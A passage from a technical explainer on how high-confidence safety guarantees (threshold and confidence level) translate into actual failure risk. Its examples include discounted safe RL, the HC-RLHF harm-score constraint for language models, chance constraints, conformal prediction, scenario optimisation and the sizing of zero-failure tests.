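Discounting can make the bound useless in a long episode. With γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, γᵀ is about 4 × 10⁻⁵, so a threshold of 0.01 gives q = 232. For a failure probability of 1%, the threshold would have to be about 4 × 10⁻⁷. The weak bound reflects a real danger, because a policy that reliably crashes at the last step would have a discounted cost of only 0.00004, well under the 0.01 threshold. The bound is tighter for the first 100 steps, where the divisor is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37, and q is 2.7%. Paternain and colleagues therefore limit their result for discounted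 costs to the steps before a time that the user chooses, and their constraint becomes stricter as that time moves later.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much discounting weakens the conversion. They write δ for the limit on the failure probability, which is ε here. A safe step costs −ε/(T + 1), an unsafe one costs 1 − ε/(T + 1), and the expected total must be at most 0. This is a signed cost, but the credits are small enough to do no damage. Without discounting, a fully safe episode earns a total credit of ε and a failing one costs at least 1 − ε. Putting L = ε, c = 1 − ε and a threshold of 0 into the formula for signed costs gives

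q = (0 + ε)/(1 − ε + ε) = ε

With discounting, the failure probability can be as high as κε, where κ is the average of 1/γᵗ over all the steps. This limit follows because the chance of any unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, which is at most the expected discounted number divided by γᵀ. The constraint limits that discounted number to ε/(T + 1) times the sum of all the γᵗ.

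The team trained a humanoid robot in ten-second episodes of 500 steps. For that length and ε = 0.01, γ = 0.999 gives κ = 1.3 and a limit of 1.3%, while γ = 0.99 gives a κ of about 30 and a limit of 30%. For 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, κ is almost 2,300, so the limit exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. A developer can restore the original 1% by dividing the credit for safe steps by κ, which makes the constraint stricter. Mestres and colleagues note that even then the two kinds of constraint are not equivalent. Any policy that meets the total-cost constraint also meets the probability constraint, but many policies that are safe enough, such as those whose rare failures last for many steps, do not meet the total-cost constraint.

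### HC-RLHF: a guarantee on a learned harm score

The most direct use of the Seldonian procedure on language models so far is HC-RLHF, the high-confidence version of Safe RLHF, from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025). It guarantees with confidence 1 − δ that the average harm score of the model's answers is at most a threshold τ (ε in the notation here). The policy is the language model, and an episode is one prompt with one answer.

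People do not assign the harm scores directly. They look at two answers to the same prompt and say which is more harmful, and a cost model learns scores that predict their choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which is standard for this, the probability that people find answer A more harmful than answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(C(A) − C(B)))

where C(A) and C(B) are the two scores. A difference of 2.2, for example, means 90%. Only the difference matters. Adding 10 to every score would leave all the predictions as they were, so the comparisons do not determine which score should be zero. But adding 10 to every score would also add 10 to the average, and could turn a pass into a fail without changing a word of any answer.

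The original Safe RLHF dealt with this by also asking people whether each answer was safe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how the training then uses two extra terms to push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out because they think the terms artificially inflate some scores and deflate others. They still treat a score above zero as harmful, although nothing in their cost model's training makes zero the boundary between harmful and harmless answers.

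Even with the extra terms restored, the average score would not give the rate of harmful answers. One model might score −12 on every answer, while another might score −20 on 80% of its answers and +20 on the other 20%. Both average −12 and so meet the same guarantee, but the second gives a harmful answer one time in five. Since the scores also have no lower limit, the formula for signed costs can't convert the average into a bound on that rate.

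In the main experiment, ε is 0 and δ is 0.1. This δ means only that at most 10% of repetitions end with a model whose average score is above zero. In the rest, the share of harmful answers could be anything. The combined bound also comes to 10%, which could easily be mistaken for a bound on the chance that the next answer is harmful. For ε = −12, another threshold tested in the paper, the same formula gives −10.7, which cannot be a probability.

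#### What the experiments tested

The procedure trains a candidate under a stricter version of the constraint, which adds a multiple of the scores' standard deviation to their average, so that the candidate is more likely to pass the safety test. The test is Student's t-test. It suits harm scores better than rare catastrophes because the scores vary from answer to answer and the average of thousands of them is roughly normal. An appendix gives a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the scores to lie in a known range.

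Chittepu and colleagues applied the method to three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. They tested the guarantee by running the procedure 30 times on the smallest model, each time with 1,000 prompts resampled from their data. Every candidate passed, and none had an average score above zero on a large held-out set. If the runs had been independent, 30 without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the rate of wrong approvals is below 9.5%, just under the guaranteed limit of 10%. But the runs resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker.

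In a second experiment they trained LLaMA3.2-3B once for each of five thresholds, with 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the safety test:

| Threshold on the average score | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF meets it | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| HC-RLHF meets it | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

They point out that one run per threshold is too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result shows that the pessimistic constraint can produce lower scores than Safe RLHF.

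They also had a GPT-4 model compare answers from the two methods on 100 new prompts. For LLaMA3.2-3B, the HC-RLHF answer was rated less harmful 46% of the time and the Safe RLHF answer 29%, with 25% ties. For helpfulness, the figures were 55%, 30% and 15%. HC-RLHF looks like an improvement on both counts, but these comparisons don't give the missing rate either, since the less harmful of two answers may still be harmful.

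#### What a test of the rate would have given

The same experiments come close to measuring the rate of unsafe answers. Between 97% and 99% of the answers from the HC-RLHF models were safe, meaning that the cost model did not score them above zero. Suppose the safety test had used an indicator cost, equal to 1 for an answer scoring above zero and 0 otherwise, and 80 of the 4,000 test answers had a cost of 1. Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.1 adds a margin of √(2.303/8,000), or 0.017, to the observed rate of 2%. The upper bound is then 3.7%, so the model would pass at ε = 0.04, and the combined bound would be 0.04 + 0.1 − 0.004 = 13.6%.

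This bound is higher than the 10% from the misreading, but it limits the chance of a definite event, that the algorithm approves a model and the model's next answer scores above zero. Most of the bound comes from δ. With δ = 0.01 the margin grows only to 0.024, so the model would pass at ε = 0.045 and the combined bound would fall to 5.5%. The bound does not measure whether people would find an answer that scores above zero harmful. To bound the rate of answers people find harmful, people would have to label the test answers, or at least enough of them to measure how often the cost model is wrong.

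### Deciding what counts as failure before the test

A developer with a graded cost can usually get a failure probability from the same test episodes by choosing the cost c at which an episode counts as catastrophic and recording a 1 for every episode that reaches it. Training can still use the graded cost.

Under Hoeffding's inequality, bounding the average of the indicator directly is never worse than bounding the average cost and applying Markov's inequality, and it is often far better. Take 20,000 test episodes with δ = 0.01 and c = 100. The margin for the indicator is √(4.605/40,000), or 1.1%. The margin through Markov's inequality is B/c times as large, where B is the most an episode can cost. If B is 100, the two margins are equal. If B is 10,000, the margin through Markov's inequality is 107%, and no policy could pass. The observed average is also less favourable with Markov's inequality,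 since an episode that costs 60 adds 0.6 to the sum of C/c and nothing to the sum of the indicator.

The developer has to choose the cut-off c before the test. If they choose it after seeing the costs of the test episodes, so that the candidate passes, the guarantee no longer holds, for the same reason that it fails when a developer tests 27 candidates and keeps any that pass. A developer who cannot settle on one definition of failure can test several and divide δ among them. With four definitions and δ = 0.01, each gets 0.0025, which raises the margin for 20,000 episodes from 1.1% to 1.2%.

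When costs come from a learned model, the definition of catastrophe must also specify who or what decides whether one has occurred. "The score exceeds 5" and "two of three reviewers call the answer dangerous" are both usable indicators, but they describe different catastrophes, and only the first can be checked on 20,000 answers without reviewers.

### Training for a low failure probability

Testing the indicator is simple, but a candidate trained on average cost may keep failing the test, in which case the algorithm approves nothing. The alternative is to train with a *chance constraint*, which requires the probability of a bad episode to stay below a limit. This is harder than limiting the average cost.

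An indicator cost is a sparse signal because it gives a single yes or no for the whole episode, while a graded cost shows after every step whether things are getting worse. In the simplest method of Chen and colleagues, the safety part of the update is zero unless every step of the episode was safe. Most episodes fail early in training, so the policy learns almost nothing about safety from them. Their improved method also learns to estimate, at each step, the chance of staying safe until the end, so it can use the safe part of an episode that later fails.

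*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) reports the same difficulty with a simulated vehicle that has to reach a target while avoiding obstacles. The reward for success comes only at the end, which can make learning slow or unstable. The workaround is to train first for the highest possible chance of success and then to balance safety against the other costs. The vehicle took conservative routes, possibly because it started from the most cautious policy.

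Mestres and colleagues found that assigning a cost to whole-episode failure tended to stall learning, and returned to a cost for each step. They also smoothed it, so that the credit for a safe step shrinks as the robot approaches the edge of the safe region. Because the smoothed cost is never lower than the original, the limit of κε still holds. In simulation, the humanoid robot learned to walk, squat and crawl with far fewer safety violations than under PPO, a standard training algorithm with no safety constraint. The policies then worked on the real robot.

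The paper's guarantee for the training process is harder to satisfy. To keep the sampling error in the estimated failure probability within one percentage point, with 95% confidence across all 1,000 updates, the theorem requires more than 200,000 episodes per update. The paper acknowledges that its experiments used fewer, and the robots were much safer than the loose bounds guaranteed.

A chance constraint also complicates planning. Expected costs add up, so the best action depends only on the current situation. But the chance of going over a budget depends on how much the episode has already used, as Lu and Yi explain, so the policy has to track that amount. The set of acceptable policies also loses the convexity that makes expected-cost problems easy to optimize. Lu and Yi's algorithm handles this with a table of failure probabilities for each combination of situation, remaining budget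 and time.

They prove that the extra difficulty lies in the computation and the data required need not grow much. The data needed to certify a policy rises with the inverse square of its safety margin, so halving the gap between its failure probability and the limit quadruples the data needed. On the power grid, their algorithm returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials with 1,500 samples for each combination of situation and action, whereas the version with an expected-cost constraint returned none with 10,000. However, the proof assumes that a solver can find the best policy in the table, which may take a very long time in a large problem.

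The effort can improve safety. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated lunar lander to stay below a speed limit throughout the descent, aiming to succeed in 95% of landings. The lander met the limit in 84.3% of landings without any constraint, 89.0% with a constraint on total cost, and 93.3% and 95.3% with their two chance-constrained methods. In a simulated driving task, the chance-constrained method was safe in 99% of episodes, compared with 89% for the method with a total-cost constraint, and earned almost twice the reward. Its advantage in reward was smaller in a second task.

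#### Constraints on the worst outcomes

Some measures concentrate on bad outcomes and fall between the average cost and the failure probability. Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe them as a compromise, since an average may be a poor guide to safety and a chance constraint is difficult to handle. The best known is *conditional value at risk*, the average cost of the worst episodes, for example the worst 1%.

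If the worst 1% of episodes cost less than c on average, fewer than 1% of all episodes can cost c or more, because otherwise every episode in the worst 1% would cost at least c. So q is 0.01, even if costs can be negative. However, a few extreme episodes can make a policy fail the constraint even when its failure probability is acceptable. If one episode in a thousand costs 10,000 and the rest cost nothing, the worst 1% cost 1,000 on average, which is ten times a limit of 100, although only 0.1% of episodes reach that limit.

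Some of the HC-RLHF team have since moved away from averages as well. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that a limit on expected cost misses rare catastrophes, and they compare the whole distribution of a model's harm scores with that of a reference model. Their ideal is *stochastic dominance*, which means that the new model's scores exceed any given cut-off no more often than the reference model's do. If a developer knew that the reference model's scores exceed a particular cut-off at most 1% of the time, dominance would give q = 0.01 for the new model at that cut-off.

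The constraint actually used in training is weaker. It pairs the two models' scores in order from lowest to highest, adds up the improvements and requires the total to reach a set amount, ignoring any pairs where the new model is worse. Suppose every answer from the reference model scores 1, while the new model scores 0 on 99% of its answers and 100 on the rest. The improvements add up to 0.99, and the 1% of answers that became a hundred times worse do not reduce that total. In the paper's experiments, models trained this way were less harmful than Safe RLHF models, including on unfamiliar prompts. But a developer who wanted a value for q would still have to choose a cut-off and test how often the answers exceed it.

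## When the combined bound is close to the true risk and when it is far above it

For the insulin patient, 5.95% is the highest risk that ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 allow. The actual risk that the algorithm approves new settings and an emergency follows the next day is

Pr(correct approval) × (average p after a correct approval) + Pr(wrong approval) × (average p after a wrong approval)

This equals the combined bound only if the algorithm always approves something, correctly approved policies fail on exactly 1% of days, wrong approvals happen in exactly 5% of repetitions, and wrongly approved policies fail every day. Relaxing these conditions one at a time gives:

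| Change | Risk |
|---|---|
| None | 5.95% |
| The algorithm approves only half the time (45% correctly, 5% wrongly) | 5.45% |
| Correctly approved policies fail on 0.2% of days | 5.19% |
| Wrong approvals happen in 0.5% of repetitions | 1.50% |
| Wrongly approved policies fail on 10% of days | 1.45% |
| All four at once | 0.15% |

Making the good policies safer barely lowers the bound here, because wrong approvals account for 5 of its 5.95 percentage points. To lower it substantially, a developer has to know that wrong approvals are either rarer than δ or less harmful than the worst case.

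Suppose no policy that the algorithm can return fails more than a fraction M of the time, where M is at least ε. A wrong approval followed by a catastrophe then has probability at most δM, and the bound becomes

(1 − δ)ε + δM

For example, the patient might have an alarm that prevents an emergency on at least nine days out of ten, however bad the settings are. Then M = 0.1 and the bound is 1.45%. The expert who was sure that any error was at most a factor of 100 was using M = 100ε.

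Wrong approvals can also be far rarer than δ. In the earlier simulator test, a candidate passed if it had at most 26 emergencies in 20,000 days. A candidate with an emergency on exactly 1% of days would have about 200, and its chance of having 26 or fewer is below 10⁻⁵⁰. The nominal δ was still 5% because Hoeffding's inequality is very loose for rare events.

### A held-out test gives the larger of ε and δ

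When a procedure tests a candidate on data separate from the data used to choose it, a smaller bound holds without extra knowledge about the policies. This bound requires a test that is valid for every candidate, meaning that any candidate with p above ε has at most a δ chance of passing.

Suppose a candidate has failure probability p and passes the test with probability a. The next episode is independent of the test, so the chance that the candidate passes and then fails is a · p.

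- If p ≤ ε, then a · p ≤ ε, because a is at most 1.
- If p > ε, then a · p ≤ δ, because a is at most δ and p is at most 1.

Either way, the risk is at most max(ε, δ). The candidate is random because it depends on the first part of the data, but this bound holds for every candidate, so it also holds for the average over candidates. For the patient, the bound is 5% instead of 5.95%. The reduction is largest when ε and δ are equal. If both are 0.01, the bound falls from 1.99% to 1%.

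The two contributions can't simply be summed, because no candidate is both safe and dangerous. If a share b of candidates is dangerous, the risk is at most (1 − b)ε + bδ. A developer who knew that at most 10% of candidates are dangerous could lower the patient's bound to 1.4%.

The high-confidence guarantee alone implies none of this. It is consistent with the worst case, in which 5% of datasets lead to settings that always fail, the rest lead to settings with p = 0.01, and the procedure approves them all. A valid held-out test would reject at least 95% of the settings that always fail, so the risk would be at most 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 1.2%.

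The risk can also come close to the full bound when an algorithm tests many candidates on the same data and picks among those that pass. Suppose it has 28 candidates and allows each a wrong approval with probability δ/28. One candidate has p = ε and always passes the test. The other 27 have p = 1, but each passes on a different δ/28 of the datasets, and the algorithm prefers them when they do. The test is valid for each candidate separately, but the algorithm has 27 chances to pick a bad one, so it approves a bad candidate 4.82% of the time and the risk is 5.77%.

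No bound smaller than max(ε, δ) holds for every valid test. A test that approved a random 5% of candidates without using the data would be valid, and if every candidate always failed, the risk would be exactly 5%. Real tests use the data, and the worse a policy is, the less likely it is to pass.

### Very dangerous policies almost never pass

A zero-failure test approves a candidate only if n independent test episodes contain no failure. A candidate with failure probability p passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that it passes and then fails in the next episode is

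p(1 − p)ⁿ

This is small when p is small, because failures are rare, and small when p is large, because the candidate rarely passes. Its derivative is

(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 − (n + 1)p)

which is zero at p = 1/(n + 1). The maximum is therefore

1/(n + 1) · (n/(n + 1))ⁿ ≈ 1/(e(n + 1))

where e is about 2.718. The approximation works because (n/(n + 1))ⁿ gets close to 1/e as n grows.

With n = 4,603, the test gives ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, so the combined bound is 0.01099. This is nearly 140 times the maximum of p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 0.00008.

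| Failure probability p | Chance of passing | Chance of passing and then failing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 95.5% | 0.0000096 |
| 0.0001 | 63% | 0.000063 |
| 0.00022 (the worst case) | 37% | 0.000080 |
| 0.001 (the threshold) | 1% | 0.000010 |
| 0.002 | 0.01% | 0.0000002 |
| 0.01 | about 10⁻²⁰ | about 10⁻²² |

The worst candidate has a failure probability of about a fifth of ε, so it meets the threshold. Candidates above the threshold contribute at most εδ, or 0.00001, because p(1 − p)ⁿ decreases as p rises above ε. The combined bound allows for a policy that passes the test 1% of the time and then always fails, but a policy that always fails would fail on the first test episode.

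The same calculation works for a test that allows some failures. In the simulator test that allowed 26 emergencies in 20,000 days, the worst candidate would have about 21 emergencies on average and pass about 88% of the time. The chance that it passes and then has an emergency the next day is about 0.09%. The combined bound for that test was 5.95%, more than sixty times as high.

These figures hold for any candidates, as long as the test data played no part in choosing them and the test episodes resemble real use. But like the combined bound, they don't limit the chance of failure *given* approval, which matters if a developer keeps testing new candidates until one passes. If every candidate has p = 0.001 and gets a fresh zero-failure test, this takes about 100 attempts on average, and the approved candidate still fails once in 1,000 episodes, 12.5 times as often as the single-test limit.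 With at most k attempts, the limit on the risk is k times the single-test figure.

### Exact error rates in conformal prediction

A curve can show how much information the combined bound leaves out. For each number v between 0 and 1, it plots the chance that the procedure ends with an approved policy whose failure probability is above v. The curve never rises as v increases, and the area under it is exactly the chance of approval followed by catastrophe.

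A high-confidence guarantee limits the curve's height at v = ε to at most δ. Before ε the height could be as much as 1, and after ε it could stay at δ until v = 1. The area under those two steps is ε + δ(1 − ε), which is the combined bound. So the bound is close to the true risk when the curve is close to these two steps, and far above it when the curve drops quickly towards zero.

For some methods we know the whole curve. One is *split conformal prediction*, which adds a margin of error to the predictions of any model. Suppose a model predicts the patient's lowest blood sugar for the next day. The method takes calibration days that were not used to train the model, measures the prediction error on each, and sets the margin from those errors. Here a failure is a day when the error exceeds the margin.

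With 999 calibration days, the strictest cut-off sets the margin to the largest of the 999 errors. If the days are independent and alike, the next day's error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 errors. It exceeds the margin only if it is the largest, so the average failure probability is 0.001.

The failure probability for one set of calibration days could be higher or lower than the average across such sets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives its exact distribution. With n calibration points and a cut-off that leaves k − 1 of them outside the margin, the failure probability follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, whose mean is k/(n + 1). This assumes that no two errors are equal, and ties can only make failures rarer. For k = 1 and n = 999, the chance that the failure probability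 exceeds v is (1 − v)⁹⁹⁹.

Every choice of ε therefore gives a valid guarantee with δ = (1 − ε)⁹⁹⁹ and a combined bound of ε + (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰⁰. The lowest combined bound is 0.0079, at ε = 0.0069 and δ = 0.001. This is almost eight times the true average risk of 0.001, even though both numbers are for the same procedure and the guarantee is exact.

Adding a few more points on the curve recovers most of the difference. The failure probability exceeds 0.001 with probability 36.8%, 0.003 with probability 5.0%, and 0.01 with probability 0.004%. The area under the steps through these three points is

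0.001 + 0.368 × 0.002 + 0.050 × 0.007 + 0.00004 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0021

which is about a quarter of the best bound from a single pair. A developer who can calculate δ for several thresholds should therefore report several pairs, provided they all apply to the same procedure.

The combined bound is much closer to the true risk when failures are common and data is plentiful. With 9,999 calibration points and an average failure rate of 10%, the rate varies little between calibration sets (its standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points), and the best combined bound is about 11%. When failures are rare, the rate varies much more relative to its average, so a developer needs a threshold several times the average to reach high confidence.

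A crude method of calculating the confidence level loosens the bound further. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2018) gives an exact condition, based on the binomial distribution, and a simpler one based on Hoeffding's inequality. With 999 calibration points, the strictest cut-off and δ = 0.001, the exact condition gives ε = 0.0069, as above. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.0598, and another formula in the paper, designed for small failure rates, gives 0.0186. With Hoeffding's inequality the combined bound is about 0.061, sixty times the true average. Most of that excess comes from the inequality and would remain even with a perfect way of combining ε and δ.

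The average of 1/(n + 1) is also e times the maximum chance that a zero-failure test with the same n approves a candidate that then fails. The conformal method fits its margin to the calibration data, so it always returns a margin with no failures on those data. A zero-failure test rejects many candidates, which makes it less likely to approve one that then fails.

### Designs fitted to sampled constraints

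*Scenario optimisation* gives a similar exact result for problems with more than one quantity to choose. For example, an engineer might want to heat a building as cheaply as possible while keeping it comfortable in uncertain weather. The method draws K random weather scenarios and finds the cheapest plan that keeps the building comfortable in all of them. The failure probability is the chance that the plan doesn't keep the building comfortable in a new scenario.

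Usually only a few of the sampled scenarios affect the plan. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) defines a *support constraint* as a scenario whose removal would lower the cost. In a convex problem, where every local optimum is also a global optimum, there are at most d support constraints, where d is the number of quantities being chosen.

If we draw K + 1 scenarios and leave one out at random, the average failure probability is the chance that the plan fitted to the other K fails in the omitted one. It can fail there only if adding the omitted scenario would change the plan, which makes that scenario a support constraint of the full set. At most d of the K + 1 scenarios are support constraints, so the average failure probability is at most d/(K + 1). *A note on the expected probability of constraint violation* derives the exact value by a similar count,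 with the expected number of support constraints in place of d.

Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, give the full distribution of the failure probability for *fully supported* problems, which always have exactly d support constraints. The chance that the failure probability exceeds ε equals the chance of fewer than d successes in K independent trials that each succeed with probability ε. In other convex problems, this binomial formula gives an upper limit. For d = 1 the formula is (1 − ε)ᴷ, the same curve as for the strictest conformal cut-off.

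A controller that repeatedly solves such a problem shows how much the average can matter in practice. In *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues (2013) simulated a system with two quantities that were meant to stay above 1 despite random disturbances, though one or both could fall below 1 in up to 10% of time steps. At each step the controller drew new scenarios, planned five steps ahead, and carried out only the first step of the plan.

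Only two of the quantities in the plan affect the first step, so d = 2. With 19 scenarios, the average failure probability is therefore at most 2/20, or 10%. The controller broke the limit in 9.87% of 10,000 steps. Combining the best pair of ε and δ from the exact distribution for 19 scenarios would give a bound of about 26%.

Earlier methods, which required high confidence at every step and did not exploit the structure of the problem, needed about 400 scenarios. They broke the limit about 0.05% of the time, 200 times less often than allowed, and in this problem extra safety reduces performance. Schildbach and colleagues could use the average because the controller draws new scenarios at every step, so an unlucky draw affects only one step.

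The controller came so close to 10% because the optimal plans lie near the edge of what is allowed. In such problems, correctly approved policies tend to be close to the threshold. Drawing many more scenarios and discarding the most restrictive ones makes the controller's behaviour less erratic, but its violation rate is then further from 10%. It broke the limit 7.37% of the time with 702 scenarios and 50 discarded, and 8.74% of the time with 5,723 scenarios and 500 discarded.

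### Observed error rates

When the exact distribution is unknown, experiments can show which of the conditions for equality fail. Javanmardi and colleagues tested classifiers that return a set of labels on data where people disagree about the right label. For each input, the set should contain the label with probability at least 90%, so ε = 0.1. In one experiment, the method guaranteed this for at least 70% of inputs, so δ = 0.3. This δ covers the random draw of both the input and the calibration data. The guaranteed overall coverage is then 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%, so the error rate is at most 37%.

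| Data | Inputs that met the 90% condition | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 84% | 5% |
| ChaosNLI (pairs of sentences) | 92% | 6% |
| QualityMRI (medical scans) | 100% | 10% |
| Guarantee | at least 70% | at most 37% |

On the medical scans, the error rate was exactly ε. Every input met the 90% coverage condition, so δ contributed nothing, and coverage was right at 90% because the method returns the smallest sets that meet the condition. On the photographs, 16% of inputs missed the condition. If their sets had never contained the right label, the error rate would have been at least 16%. It was 5%, so most of those sets must still have contained the label much of the time.

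In a second experiment, the researchers calibrated the method to meet the condition for 90% of inputs. The guaranteed coverage was 81%, and the observed coverage was 98%, 95% and 99% on the three datasets. The condition held for 90%, 91% and 94% of inputs, so δ was nearly exact for the photographs and sentences. But the error rate on the photographs was 2%, against a bound of 19%, so both the sets that met the condition and those that missed it must have done far better than the worst case.

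### When the bound is nearly attained

The combined bound is close to the true risk if all the wrong approvals share a cause that the test cannot detect. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the real insulin pump uses different units from the simulator, making every dose dangerously large. The settings can pass 4,603 simulated days without an emergency whether or not the pump has this defect. If it does not, the chance that the settings pass and then cause an emergency is at most 0.00008. The total risk could therefore be as high as 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00008, or 0.01008, which is close to the combined bound of 0.01099 for ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01.

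More simulated days would not help, because the defect would not show up in any of them. The 1% here is a judgment about the pump. The δ of the zero-failure test is also 1%, but it covers only bad luck in the test, so a developer who has only that figure has not allowed for the defect.

Something similar can happen when an algorithm uses all its data for both fitting and calibration. In *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, Bian and Barber (2023) study *full conformal prediction*, which does this to avoid wasting data and has an average error rate of at most a chosen level, say 10%. They prove that for some prediction algorithms, nearly all of that 10% can come from training sets on which the method fails almost every time. With a million data points, at least 7.8% of training sets can be like this. The same holds for the jackknife+, a method that refits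 the model with each data point left out in turn.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a similar result by constructing an example. They give each data point a whole number based on its features, add up the numbers in the training set, and take the remainder after dividing by the number of points. If the remainder falls in roughly the lowest tenth of its range, the method fails on almost every new point. The problem can't be detected from a single data point, because the remainder depends on the total.

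Bian and Barber describe the construction as highly degenerate, and ordinary algorithms may behave much better. But in their experiments, error rates could vary widely between training sets when the prediction algorithm was unstable. Split conformal prediction avoids this problem, as a held-out test does, because the calibration data play no part in fitting the model.

#### Experts with one point of belief

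In the other case, an expert states only one pair of ε and δ, and the combined bound may be much higher than the mean of the expert's full beliefs. The gap depends on the *tail*, meaning how bad the expert thinks the system could be if it misses the threshold.

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the failure probability follows a bell curve. Such a distribution has a long tail towards high failure probabilities. They compare experts who all consider 0.003 the most likely value but differ in how sure they are:

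| | Fairly sure | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely failure probability | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Confidence that it is below 0.01 | 99% | 67% |
| Mean failure probability | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| Combined bound with ε = 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

The unsure expert should therefore expect failures two and a half times as often, despite having the same best guess. About two thirds of that expert's mean comes from the third of the distribution that lies above 0.01. In general, the mean is e^(1.5σ²) times the most likely value, where σ is the spread of the logarithm. This factor is about 9 when σ = 1.2 and about 76 when σ = 1.7.

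This matters for safety standards that sort systems into bands by failure probability. The unsure expert's most likely value is well inside the band from 0.001 to 0.01, but the mean is at the band's upper edge. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related electronics, requires only 70% confidence in some of its data. In their example, that level of confidence would nearly push the mean into the next worse band.

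The combined bound rises far more than the mean, from 0.02 to 0.33, because it treats the 33% doubt as certain failure. The unsure expert doesn't believe that. The same distribution gives 99.9% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1. Using this second pair as well brings the bound down to

0.01 + 0.33 × 0.09 + 0.001 × 0.9 ≈ 0.04

which is four times the mean instead of 33 times. Even one well-chosen pair would help: the best one for this distribution, at about ε = 0.045, gives 0.061. But Bishop and colleagues warn that it is hard to get even one or two such pairs from an expert, and that experts are very poor at judging the extreme tails of a distribution.

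The judgments of the twelve safety specialists in the exercise give this shape some support. The nine who broadly trusted the system were 90% confident that its probability of failure on a demand was at most 0.01, and their mean was about 0.01. The 10% of their belief above 0.01 can contribute at most 0.01 to that mean, so they expected a system that missed the threshold to fail on at most one demand in ten on average. With M = 0.1, the bound falls from 0.109 to 0.019.

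Suppose, for illustration, that the three doubters thought the system would fail on half of all demands. If all twelve opinions count equally, the mean is 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.13. The group's doubt about the 0.01 threshold is now 32.5%, so the combined bound is 0.33, only two and a half times the mean. If the doubters thought the system would fail every time, the mean would be 0.26 and the bound would still be 0.33.

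## Choosing the threshold, the confidence level and the number of test episodes

Suppose the maker of the insulin calculator wants at most a 1% chance (the target r) that new settings pass a test and then cause an emergency the next day. Test days cost money, so the maker wants as few as possible. Many pairs of ε and δ meet the target. For example, the combined bound is just under 1% with ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.005, and also with ε = 0.009 and δ = 0.001. But the maker needs 1,058 test days without an emergency for the first pair and only 765 for the second.

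### The size of a zero-failure test

A policy with failure probability p passes a zero-failure test of n episodes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is above ε, this is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the test keeps wrong approvals to at most δ if (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε))

For small ε the denominator is almost exactly ε, so n is roughly ln(1/δ)/ε.

| | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 10⁻⁶ |
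|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 1,375 |
| ε = 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 13,809 |
| ε = 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 138,149 |

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality needed 14,979 episodes without a failure, fifty times as many as the 299 here.

Dividing ε by ten multiplies the number of test episodes by ten, but dividing δ by 50,000, from 0.05 to one in a million, multiplies it by only about 4.6. Lowering δ takes relatively few extra episodes because each one multiplies a bad policy's chance of passing by at most 1 − ε. At ε = 0.01, 69 more episodes are enough to halve δ.

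Confidence can be cheaper still when an algorithm fits a design to sampled scenarios. Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, describe a controller that plans directly from recorded data. They use a standard result by which

(2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + d)

scenarios are enough, where d is the number of quantities being chosen. (They write β for δ.) They call the confidence level "inexpensive to tighten", and with many quantities it costs almost nothing. For d = 50 and ε = 0.01, going from δ = 0.05 to δ = 10⁻⁶ raises the number of scenarios from about 10,600 to about 12,800, or 20%.

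### Dividing the target between ε and δ

Since a small δ is cheap and a small ε is expensive, most of the target should go to ε. To find the best division, write the combined bound as (1 − ε)(1 − δ) = 1 − r. For small numbers this means ε ≈ r − δ, so the number of test episodes is about

n ≈ ln(1/δ) / (r − δ)

Lowering δ increases the numerator slowly, and it also increases the denominator, because it leaves more of the target for ε. Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives (r − δ)/δ = ln(1/δ), or

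δ(1 + ln(1/δ)) = r

At this point ε ≈ δ ln(1/δ), and substituting that into the formula for n gives n ≈ 1/δ. So the best test of about 1,000 episodes has a δ of about 0.001.

For r = 0.01, the solution is δ ≈ 0.0013 and ε ≈ 0.0087, which takes 760 episodes. An even split, with δ and ε both at 0.00501, takes 1,054. The number of episodes changes very little near the best split, so there is no need to solve the equation. Giving a tenth of the target to δ and the rest to ε takes at most about 1% more episodes than the best split for any target between 0.01 and 10⁻⁶.

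#### Good policies that fail the test

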